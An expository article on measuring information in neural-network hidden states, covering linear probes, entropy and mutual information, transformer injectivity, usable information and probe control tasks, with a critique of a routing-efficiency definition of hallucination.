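# Available and used information in neural networks: definitions, measurement, and what information budgets say about errors

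## Information, hidden states and probes

The numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output can contain more information about the correct answer than the output shows. Researchers who work on language models, the networks behind chatbots, have tried to define and measure this difference, and some have based error guarantees on it. Most of their tools come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon published in 1948.

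*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) tests whether several small open-weight models can recall a word from earlier in a prompt. An example prompt begins "KEY1 = [apple]", continues with hundreds of words of filler, gives "KEY2 = [banana]", adds as much filler again, and ends with "What is KEY1?" and an open bracket for the answer. In the main experiments, the filler also contained twelve extra copies of the competing word, which is "banana" in this example. With enough filler, the models often completed the bracket with a wrong word such as "banana". Yet a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of one of these models identified the correct word on the failed prompts far more often than chance.

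Saying that a model "had the answer" can mean three things. The answer may be in the prompt, which anyone can check by reading it. It may be recoverable from the model's internal numbers, which takes a classifier or some other instrument to show. Or it may drive the output, so that altering the part of the internal state that carries "apple" would alter the word the model produces. In the KEY1 case, the answer is in the prompt by construction, and the classifier is evidence that the internal state still carries it. Any influence it had on the output was too weak to make the model produce "apple" instead of "banana". *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) separates carrying information from playing a causal role with the example of a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about which ink the printing factory had in stock, but that information doesn't help anyone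 navigate.

The distinction matters because a model that lacks an answer needs new material, such as a retrieved document or further training, while a model that contains the answer but doesn't output it needs a repair somewhere between its internal state and its output. If the answer is missing, no classifier should be able to recover it from the internal state. Showing that an answer is present but unreported requires evidence both that it is in the internal state and that the output fails to follow it.

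### From prompt to hidden state to output

The models in question are transformers, which split the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replace each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions in the prompt to the current one, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector already there, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

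In the KEY1 prompt, the last position is the open bracket after the question. The model computes its scores for the next word only from the final-layer vector at that position. This vector, the hidden state H, therefore has to contain everything about the prompt that affects those scores. Any information about apple that affects the answer has to reach H through the attention steps, across all the filler.

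The last step multiplies H by a matrix to produce the logits, one score for each token in the model's vocabulary. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If banana had a logit of 3, apple had a logit of 2 and there were no other tokens, softmax would give them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Karim and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so a token with a slightly lower logit has no effect on the output.

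A model can output the wrong answer even when H contains the right one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that H has only two numbers. The first is +1 when KEY1 is apple and −1 when KEY1 is banana. The second uses the same code for the fruit that appeared most recently. The KEY1 prompt then gives H = (1, −1). Suppose the output matrix scores apple as the first number plus three times the second, and scores banana as the negative of that sum. Apple gets 1 − 3 = −2, banana gets +2, and the model outputs banana. A reader who looked only at the first number would correctly answer apple for every prompt of this kind.

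### Linear probes

A linear probe is a trained version of that reader. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the technique for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Their probe takes a hidden state H and computes softmax(AH + b), where the matrix A holds one row of weights for each possible answer and b is a list of constants. This is nearly the same operation as the model's last step, except that the researcher fits the weights to the question of interest instead of using the model's.

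To train a probe, a researcher runs many prompts with known answers through the model, saves the hidden state each time, and adjusts A and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct answer. The problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The model stays frozen while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without changing what they measure. For language models, the usual practice, which *LPASS* (2025) describes, is to put one probe after each layer and have it predict a simple property of the input, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

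Researchers have to test a probe on hidden states they did not use to fit it. In the KEY1 experiments, Karim and colleagues collected 800 prompts for each condition, fitted the probe on half of them and tested it on the other half. With about 50 candidate words, that leaves about eight training examples per word. If the hidden state has 2,000 numbers, the probe has 100,000 weights to fit to 400 examples, so it could match almost any labels, including random ones. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe's readings are meaningless in that situation. Testing on the held-out half guards against this, and so, to a degree, does the penalty on large weights that Karim and colleagues also applied. On the held-out prompts, the probe has to beat 2%, the success rate of a blind guess among 50 words.

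A good probe score on held-out data does not by itself show that a network has learned to use the property being decoded. Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Similarly, Yetman notes that a probe may extract something from a language model that the model's later layers cannot, which is one reason researchers keep probes small and linear. Failure is even harder to interpret, because a probe that finds nothing may only be too simple for the form in which the model stores the answer. Yetman therefore counts probe failure as poor evidence that the information is absent.

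### Entropy and mutual information

Accuracy is an awkward measure of how much information a hidden state contains. A score of 50% is no better than chance with two equally likely candidates, but far better than chance with fifty. Information theory measures both cases on the same scale.

It starts from surprise. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log p, so a certain event has none and a lottery win has a great deal. Entropy is the average surprise over everything that could happen. For the correct answer V,

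H(V) = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over the candidate answers v. (By convention, H followed by a variable in brackets is an entropy, while H alone here is the hidden state.) The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits and the natural logarithm gives nats, with 1 bit equal to ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Sayir (2014), in *3F1 Information Theory Course*, works out the standard cases: a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die 2.585 bits. Four symbols with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 come to 1.571 bits, less than the 2 bits of four equally likely symbols, because an observer can often guess the common one. Equal probabilities always give the maximum, which is log M for M candidates. If the correct word in the KEY1 experiment is equally likely to be any of 50, its entropy is ln 50 = 3.91 nats, or 5.64 bits.

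A variable with two outcomes, such as right or wrong, follows a Bernoulli distribution, written Ber(p), where p is the probability of the first outcome. The entropy of Ber(0.9) is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats, about half that of a fair coin.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once another variable is known. Suppose a clue always narrows the 50 words to 5 equally likely ones. The entropy of the answer given the clue is then ln 5 = 1.61 nats. Mutual information is the drop from one figure to the other:

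I(V;H) = H(V) − H(V|H).

The clue provides 3.91 − 1.61 = 2.30 nats of information. Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent, and it is symmetric, so an observer can learn as much about fire from smoke as about smoke from fire (the example is Yetman's). No hidden state, however many numbers it has, can contain more than 3.91 nats about which of 50 equally likely words is correct.

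A smaller example, used again below, has a noisy output. The correct answer is apple or banana with equal probability, and a model's output matches it 90% of the time whichever it is. Before anyone looks at the output, the uncertainty about the answer is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Afterwards it is the entropy of Ber(0.9), 0.325 nats. The output therefore carries 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits, about the answer. This is only about half of the available bit, even though the model is 90% accurate, because an observer who has to allow for a 10% error rate is still quite uncertain.

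All these quantities are averages over a population of prompts. A single KEY1 prompt has a right answer and an output, but no mutual information between them. Before talking about the information in a hidden state, a researcher must say which prompts are in the population and how often each answer occurs.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

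KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln (P(x)/Q(x)).

It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of how strongly each outcome favours P over Q. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite when P allows an outcome that Q rules out. For two Bernoulli distributions the sum has just two terms. A success rate of 90% compared with one of 5% gives

KL(Ber(0.9)‖Ber(0.05)) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.60 − 0.23 = 2.38 nats,

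or 3.43 bits. Karim and colleagues use the same pair as an illustration and print about 2.25 nats and 3.2 bits, which looks like a slip in the arithmetic. The order of the arguments matters. With the two distributions swapped, the divergence is 1.99 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Mutual information is a KL divergence. It compares how often the values of two variables occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. In the two-fruit example, each matching pair of answer and output has probability 0.45 and each mismatched pair has probability 0.05. If answer and output were independent, each of the four pairs would have probability 0.25. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.368 nats, the same figure as before.

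### The data processing inequality

In the KEY1 experiment the variables form a chain. The experimenter draws a correct answer V and writes it into a prompt W, the model turns W into a hidden state H, and the output Y depends on H alone:

V → W → H → Y.

In any such chain, later variables cannot contain more information about V than earlier ones (the data processing inequality), so I(V;Y) ≤ I(V;H) ≤ I(V;W). This is because anyone who has H can compute Y from it, and so can guess V at least as well as someone who has only Y. If the hidden state in the two-fruit example identified the answer perfectly, it would contain 0.693 nats, compared with 0.368 in the output. Karim and colleagues build their measure on the ratio of two such numbers.

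A probe's prediction is also computed from H, so by the same inequality, H contains at least as much information about V as the prediction does. A successful probe therefore gives a lower bound on I(V;H), apart from sampling error.

Whether the chain holds depends on which state a researcher picks. It holds for the final-layer vector at the answer position, since the logits depend on nothing else. It can fail for the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. At the bottom of the network, that vector encodes only an open bracket and contains nothing about KEY1, but attention in later layers can still copy apple from the start of the prompt and produce a correct output.

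The inequality also does not describe how easy information is to extract. Alain and Bengio trained probes at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to identify the object in each picture. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, while a probe after the last block of layers was wrong 31% of the time, although the pixels must contain at least as much information about the object as any layer computed from them.

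## Available minus used: the mutual-information definition

Karim and colleagues use the data processing inequality to define what it means for a model to have an answer but not use it. Their definition applies to tasks in which a fixed rule g determines the correct answer V = g(W) from the prompt W. The answer is a single token from a known list of M candidates. In the KEY1 task, the rule is to look up the word next to KEY1. They call any output other than g(W) a procedural hallucination.

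For prompts with a given amount of filler, they take the chain V → W → H → Y and define three quantities:

- available information, I(V;H)
- used information, I(V;Y)
- routing efficiency, η = I(V;Y) / I(V;H)

The ratio η lies between 0 and 1. It is at most 1 by the data processing inequality, and at least 0 because mutual information is never negative. The hidden state H must contain some information about V, because otherwise the ratio is 0/0. The same bounds hold when the model samples its output from its probabilities, as long as the random draw is independent of V given H.

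Because Y depends on H alone, the difference I(V;H) − I(V;Y) equals I(V;H|Y), which is how much more someone who has seen the output could learn about the correct answer from the hidden state. Karim and colleagues point out that a researcher can show this difference is positive without knowing I(V;H) exactly, by finding a probe whose predictions have more mutual information with V than the model's output does.

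The definition can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models answer "banana" to every prompt in a task where KEY1 is apple or banana with equal probability. Both are right half the time, and both have zero used information. If the first model's hidden state contains no information about KEY1 but the second's still identifies it, available information is zero in the first model and 0.693 nats in the second.

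Routing efficiency covers only the choice among candidates, because the definition takes Y to be the candidate with the highest logit. The model may instead output a token from outside the list. In one condition with 128 tokens of repeated filler, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the correct word first among the candidates on 99.6% of prompts but output it on only 6.5%. With 50 equally likely candidates, the used information is at least 3.87 of a possible 3.91 nats, so the routing efficiency is close to 1 even though most outputs were wrong. Karim and colleagues treat such errors as a separate kind of failure, in which the model does not start to answer.

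### Outputs that are always wrong and fully efficient

Even for that choice, a model can have perfect efficiency and still get every answer wrong. Suppose the correct answer is north, east, south or west with equal probability, and a model always outputs the next direction clockwise (east when the answer is north, south when it is east, and so on). Its accuracy is 0, but anyone who knows this rule can work out the correct answer from the output, so I(V;Y) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The hidden state cannot contain more information than that about the answer, so the routing efficiency is 1.

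Now suppose another model always outputs north. It is right a quarter of the time, but its output is the same whatever the answer is, so I(V;Y) = 0. If its hidden state contains any information about the answer, its efficiency is 0, the lowest possible value, even though it is more accurate than the previous model.

This happens because mutual information measures how much an ideal observer could recover from the output using any decoding rule, including one that rotates every answer back by 90 degrees. A person who reads "east" will go east without applying that correction.

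Karim and colleagues overlook this when they write that "high error implies low used information" in a comment on their main error bound, which rests on Fano's inequality. The clockwise model is a counterexample. The bound is sound, but it gives the minimum used information compatible with an error rate, so it cannot show that used information is low. The converse is correct. Low used information does force a high error rate, as they say later in their discussion.

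How much this matters in practice depends on how the researcher builds the prompts. Suppose a model always reports the KEY2 word when asked for KEY1. If the researcher draws the KEY2 word at random from the 49 words that are not the answer, the output only rules out one candidate, and the used information is ln 50 − ln 49 = 0.02 nats. The comment is then roughly right, since the error rate is 100% and the model uses almost no information. But if the researcher gives each word its own fixed partner, such as apple with banana and cherry with plum, the output identifies the correct answer and the efficiency is 1. The model behaves the same way in both experiments and could do so without reading KEY1.

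### When the hidden state always contains the answer

The denominator of the ratio has a different problem, which is that it may never change. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformers of the usual kind almost never map two different prompts to the same final hidden state. (A function with this property is injective.) Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each position can read only itself and earlier positions, under these conditions:

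- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every layer has at least one attention head, and every component is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series describes it exactly. Softmax and smooth activation functions such as GELU qualify. Activation functions with a kink do not.
- The initial weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
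- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last position of the final layer. This vector is H in the definition.

The proof uses the fact that, for any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. So one choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that almost all choices do. If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass that token's vector through unchanged will separate them. If they differ only in earlier tokens, one attention head can bring information about the first differing token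 to the last position. Gradient descent preserves the result because, outside a set of weights of measure zero, a training step cannot compress a region with volume into a set of measure zero. There are finitely many prompt pairs, so almost all choices of weights separate every pair at once.

In the setting of Karim and colleagues, the prompt determines the answer, so if H identifies the prompt, H determines the answer too. No uncertainty about V then remains once H is known, so I(V;H) = H(V). For 50 equally likely words, the available information is 3.91 nats whether the filler is ten tokens long or two thousand. Routing efficiency becomes I(V;Y)/H(V), which statisticians call the uncertainty coefficient. This ratio measures only the output, and anyone can calculate it from the answers and outputs without examining the model's internals. In the example of the two models that always answer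 "banana", the one that had lost KEY1 entirely almost never exists.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-position vectors for all pairs, about 5 billion. They found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest final-layer vectors were 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of one millionth. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

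#### Finite precision

The theorem assumes numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round, so some long prompts must share a hidden state. A hidden state of 2,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes 32,000 bits to write down. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 1,900 tokens than possible hidden states. This reduces the available information in the KEY1 task only if rounding merges prompts that have different answers, and most of the prompts in this count are random strings of tokens that no experiment would include.

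Experiments suggest that such mergers are rare at ordinary precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested Llama-3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers. With longer prompts, the pairs that were hardest to tell apart also moved closer together, relative to the number of tokens in which they differed. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights rather than its activations. Von Strauss also notes that the proof that training preserves injectivity doesn't cover two common practices, gradient clipping and low-precision training.

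Rounding does destroy the distinction between some prompts. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that if information about position fades with distance, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. Many language models use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In this format the two vectors can become identical, and the model then cannot respond differently to the two prompts. The convergence is consistent with injectivity, since the distance between the vectors can shrink towards zero without reaching it at any finite length.

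KEY1 prompts, by contrast, differ in a word that the question asks about, and they end with the question rather than a run of repeated tokens. Karim and colleagues did not test whether rounding merges them, but the collision searches make it likely that the prompts' available information is at or near its maximum. If rounding did remove some of it, the amount would depend on the number format, so the same model could have more available information on a machine that stores more digits. The definition was not meant to measure this effect of the number format.

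#### Present in principle and hard to extract

Injectivity also doesn't determine how hard it is to read the answer from the hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at one layer. Working from left to right, it tries candidate tokens at each position, runs the model on the text recovered so far plus the candidate, and keeps the token whose hidden state matches the observed one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. But SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position, while H in the definition of available information is the vector at the last position only. Recovering a whole prompt from that single vector is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

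*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that language models are invertible on the inputs they actually receive, but for practical purposes it calls a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse function. By that standard, the hidden states after ten and after two thousand tokens of filler could differ greatly, even though mutual information is the same for both. One fix is to count only the information that a limited decoder, such as a linear probe, can extract.

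### Distance and attention

Karim and colleagues expect available information to fall as the filler gets longer. Their derivation relies on strong data processing inequalities, which bound the information about V that survives a particular noisy step to at most a fixed fraction α. Here α is the largest ratio of the KL divergence between two distributions after the step to their divergence before it.

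They picture the filler as a chain of states, V → S₀ → S₁ → … → Sₖ → H, with one step for each of the k filler tokens. Applying the strong inequality at each step gives

I(V;H) ≤ α₁ α₂ … αₖ I(V;S₀).

If every step let through at most 99% of the information, no more than 0.003% would remain after 1,024 tokens. They conclude that information decays geometrically with distance, and that restating KEY1 every 128 tokens, which they call checkpointing, works by raising the available information.

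The chain describes a recurrent network, which processes a text one token at a time and carries information forward in a single state. Information about KEY1 therefore has to be preserved through every step in between. A transformer has no such bottleneck, because attention in each layer gives the last position a weighted sum over all earlier positions. Information from the KEY1 line can reach the last position directly, however many filler tokens lie in between. The injectivity proof relies on this direct access. The vector at a filler position in the middle of the prompt may contain no information about KEY1 while H contains all of it, which would be impossible in a chain through that vector.

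*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) gives a bound for networks with several routes from source to destination. The fraction of information that gets through is at most the probability that an unbroken path would remain if nodes were removed at random, with each node surviving with probability equal to its own α. For a plain chain of k nodes with α = 0.99, that probability is 0.99ᵏ, which is the geometric decay. With a direct link from the source to the last node, the probability is 0.99 for any k, because only the last node has to survive.

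Defining Sₜ as the collection of all vectors at all positions up to t would make attention consistent with the chain. But each state would then contain the previous one, so no information would be lost between states and every α would be 1.

A further difficulty is that a trained transformer with fixed weights is deterministic. Polyanskiy and Wu explain that α equals 1 whenever a step has two possible inputs whose outputs never overlap, and any deterministic step that produces at least two different results meets this condition. Every factor in the inequality is then 1, so it reduces to the ordinary data processing inequality. This agrees with the injectivity theorem, under which no decay occurs.

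Accuracy did fall with distance in the experiments, but distance can lower accuracy without removing information. Attention weights add up to 1, so if every position had the same score, the KEY1 line would receive a share of 1/n in a prompt of n tokens. Its contribution to the sum would shrink as the prompt grew, and other words could outweigh it. Barbero and colleagues prove that a model can lose sensitivity to particular tokens in a similar way. However, a small contribution is still information as long as the numbers have enough digits to record it. If I(V;H) is already at its maximum, checkpointing can't raise it, and the improvement must come from making the answer easier for the model to read or harder for other words to outweigh.

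#### The copy-or-noise proposition

To show that geometric decay can be exact, Karim and colleagues state a proposition about "copy-or-noise" channels. Such a channel copies its input with probability α and otherwise outputs random noise. They claim that exactly a fraction α of the information survives.

We can check this with a fair coin flip. Each step copies the bit half the time and replaces it with a fresh random bit the other half. After one step, the output matches the input in all of the copied cases and half of the others, which is 75% of the time. The uncertainty about the input given the output is therefore the entropy of Ber(0.75), or 0.81 bits. The output contains only 0.19 bits of information about the input, while the proposition predicts 0.5. After a second step, 0.05 bits remain instead of the predicted 0.25.

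The variable B records whether the channel copied the input. The proof's mistake is the step from B being independent of the input to B making no difference to how much the output reveals. Someone who knows B can ignore the random bits, which they otherwise couldn't tell from copied ones, so the output reveals more to them.

The equality holds for an erasure channel, which outputs a visible blank instead of noise. The blank reveals B, so an observer knows when to trust the output. Polyanskiy and Wu give the exact fraction of the information that survives as 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of erasure. For the coin flip with noise, their results imply that at most α², or a quarter, can survive, and 0.19 is below that limit. The error in the proposition shrinks with more candidates, because noise is less likely to look like a copy. For 50 equally likely words and α = 0.5, about 34% survives.

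So the proposition holds only as an upper bound, with at most a fraction α of the information surviving. A chain of such channels would still lose information geometrically, and faster than Karim and colleagues calculated. The more serious problem for the distance argument is that a transformer is not such a chain.

### Populations and single answers

Karim and colleagues define a procedural hallucination for a single prompt, but routing efficiency and the mutual information it is built from are defined only over a population of prompts. Neither quantity can therefore be used to say that the model had a particular answer and did not use it.

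The choice of population can also change the efficiency. In the apple and banana task, suppose a model is always right on prompts with little filler and always wrong on prompts with a lot. Its efficiency is 1 on the short prompts and also 1 on the long ones, because with two candidates an output that is always wrong still identifies the right answer. On a mix of 90% short and 10% long prompts, the output matches the answer 90% of the time, the used information is 0.368 of 0.693 nats, and the efficiency drops to 0.53. A model that made errors at random on 10% of all prompts, short and long, would get the same figure.

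Looking only at the failed prompts does not solve this. With two candidates, the efficiency on failures is always 1 if both answers occur among them, for the same reason as in the long group. With 50 candidates, a wrong output rules out only one word, but some answers may be more common than others among the failures, which changes the entropy of V. Karim and colleagues acknowledge this and call the information figure they calculate from failed prompts a proxy, not a formal bound.

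Mutual information can also be calculated for a single case, as the logarithm of the correct answer's probability given the output divided by its probability without the output. The average of these values over the population is the ordinary mutual information. Each value still depends on which population supplies the probabilities. When the model in the example outputs "banana" on a long prompt whose answer is apple, the value is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 nats if the probabilities come from the mixed population. If they come from the long prompts alone, the value for the same output on the same prompt is ln(1/0.5) = +0.69 nats.

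## Information that a limited reader can extract

Mutual information does not depend on how much computation is needed to extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone else.

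The same applies inside a network. If a hidden state stored the KEY1 word in encrypted form, the available information would still be the full 3.91 nats, even if no later layer could decrypt it. We therefore have to specify a reader when we say how much information a hidden state provides.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with a reader class, the set of predictors that an observer may choose from. We can call this class R. (The literature writes it as a script V and speaks of V-information, but V is the correct answer here.) Each reader q in R takes a hidden state and returns a probability for every candidate answer. The usable information is

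I_R(H→V) = H_R(V) − H_R(V|H).

Here H_R(V|H) is the lowest average of −ln q(V|H) that readers in R can reach or approach, and H_R(V) is the lowest average log loss they can reach or approach without seeing H. Usable information is how much the best achievable log loss falls when the reader can see H. If R is the class of linear probes, a researcher fitting a probe is trying to get its average log loss down to H_R(V|H).

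Xu and colleagues require R to meet one condition, which they call optional ignorance. If one reader in R outputs some probabilities for a given H, R must also contain a reader that outputs those same probabilities for every H. Linear probes meet the condition because a probe with all its weights at zero outputs the same probabilities every time. The condition ensures that usable information is never negative, because when H doesn't improve predictions, R still contains readers that ignore it.

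When R contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. When R contains only linear probes, usable information is at most the mutual information. Unlike mutual information, usable information can change when the two variables are swapped. For example, some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If R contains only fast algorithms, the input of such a function has far more usable information about the output than the output has about the input.

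### The XOR example

Suppose H consists of two bits, a and b, from independent fair coin flips. The correct answer V is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. H determines V, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

A linear reader computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and turns it into a probability that V is 1. The margin m is the score in favour of the correct answer, which means the score itself when V is 1 and its negative when V is 0. The log loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The four cases are equally likely:

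| a | b | V | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −w₁ − w₂ − c |

The margins sum to zero for any weights. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so the average loss is at least the loss at a margin of zero, which is ln 2 nats, or 1 bit. A reader that ignores H also has a loss of 1 bit, so the usable information is 0 bits.

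A two-layer reader can compute u₁ = max(0, a + b) and u₂ = max(0, a + b − 1). Then u₁ − 2u₂ is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The score k(u₁ − 2u₂ − ½) has a margin of k/2 in all four cases. The loss approaches zero as k grows, so the usable information for this reader class is 1 bit.

### Processing can raise usable information

Suppose the network itself computes u₁ and u₂ in its next layer. A linear reader gets 1 bit from that layer and none from the layer before it. Processing has increased the usable information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information.

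The inequality relies on an observer who can compute the next layer's state from H. A linear reader can't, because computing u₁ and u₂ requires a nonlinear step. If the layer only multiplied H by a matrix, a linear reader could absorb that matrix into its own weights, and usable information could not increase.

This is why Alain and Bengio's linear probes did much better on the late layers of an image classifier than on the raw pixels. Usable information can also fall. In *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) read each layer of a language model through its own output head and found that usable information rose and fell with depth.

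The data processing inequality limits routing efficiency to at most 1, but this limit no longer applies if usable information replaces available information in the denominator. Suppose the XOR state has a third bit, a hint that matches V 75% of the time regardless of a and b. The best linear reader uses only the hint, which provides 0.19 bits about V. If later layers compute the XOR correctly, the output contains 1 bit about V, and the ratio is 5.3.

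The ratio can exceed 1 even at the final layer, because choosing the highest logit is also nonlinear. Suppose two answers are equally likely and H is a single number whose sign points to the correct one 90% of the time. When the sign is wrong, H is nine times as large. The sign alone contains 0.368 nats, as in the noisy two-fruit example. A linear reader extracts no information from H, because for any weight it puts on H, the rare large errors raise its loss at least as much as the other cases lower it.

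### Strong probes and simple probes

Researchers who probe language models for grammar have long disagreed about which reader class to use. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the strongest probe available. Their goal is to estimate the mutual information between H and the labels. The entropy of the labels minus the probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound, which falls short by the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities given H and the probe's probabilities. More accurate probabilities shrink this gap, so on this view there is no reason to prefer a weaker probe.

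They tested this on BERT, an early transformer language model, by training 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Given BERT's vector for the word, the best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits, compared with 0.39 for fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In Basque, BERT did worse than fastText (0.36 against 0.29 bits). This could not happen with perfect probes, because BERT's vector also identifies the word. They attribute it to the difficulty of learning from limited data.

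Pimentel and colleagues also raise the best objection to their own position. If BERT produces different vectors for every sentence, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does (the injectivity theorem has the same consequence for available information). A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, not of BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) conclude that mutual information was never the right goal, because a code that assigns each sentence its own integer would have the same mutual information with any grammatical property as BERT's vectors but would be much less useful.

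#### Control tasks

A strong probe may also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, they found:

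| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one memorises much better. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4 points), which suggests that its success on the second layer depended less on recognising individual words.

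Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, even though memory is part of knowing a language. Another problem is that the control score depends on the hidden state as well as the probe, because the probe can look up a word's tag only if it can identify the word from the hidden state. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks on similar grounds, after a probe that its other tests had favoured scored 74.48% on random tags.

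A word-level control would be useless in the KEY1 task. If a researcher gives each of the 50 candidate words a different random label, a linear probe can keep exactly the same accuracy by reordering the rows of its weight matrix. Its selectivity is therefore zero, however clearly the hidden state encodes the word.

A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which chain-of-thought hidden states will recover the correct answer when patched into a model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

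#### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of learning a probe in its score. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe too, so the bits needed to communicate it count towards the total.

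One way to count the bits is with an online code. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the data uncompressed. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total code is short if the probe can learn the pattern from few examples. A second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

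The test case was ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. A probe with two hidden layers correctly predicted 93.7% of the real tags and 96.3% of the random ones, so judging by accuracy alone, the layer would seem to encode random tags better than real ones. The online code was 173 kilobits long for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, and description length did so in none.

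Hewitt and colleagues reply that a researcher using description length must still choose a family of probes, and that a penalty for complexity has much the same role as the choice of a reader class. Description length can also mislead when used to judge what the rest of a network can read, because it measures how hard it is for a new reader to learn the mapping from hidden states to labels. The network's later layers are already trained, and they may implement a complicated mapping that a new probe would need a great many examples to learn.

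#### Conditioning on a baseline

Researchers often judge a hidden state by comparing its probe score with that of a simple baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word. Hewitt and colleagues show that this comparison can mislead. For example, a hidden state might encode the part of speech only for words that have more than one, such as "love". It would score below the baseline because most words are unambiguous, even though it contains the information the baseline lacks.

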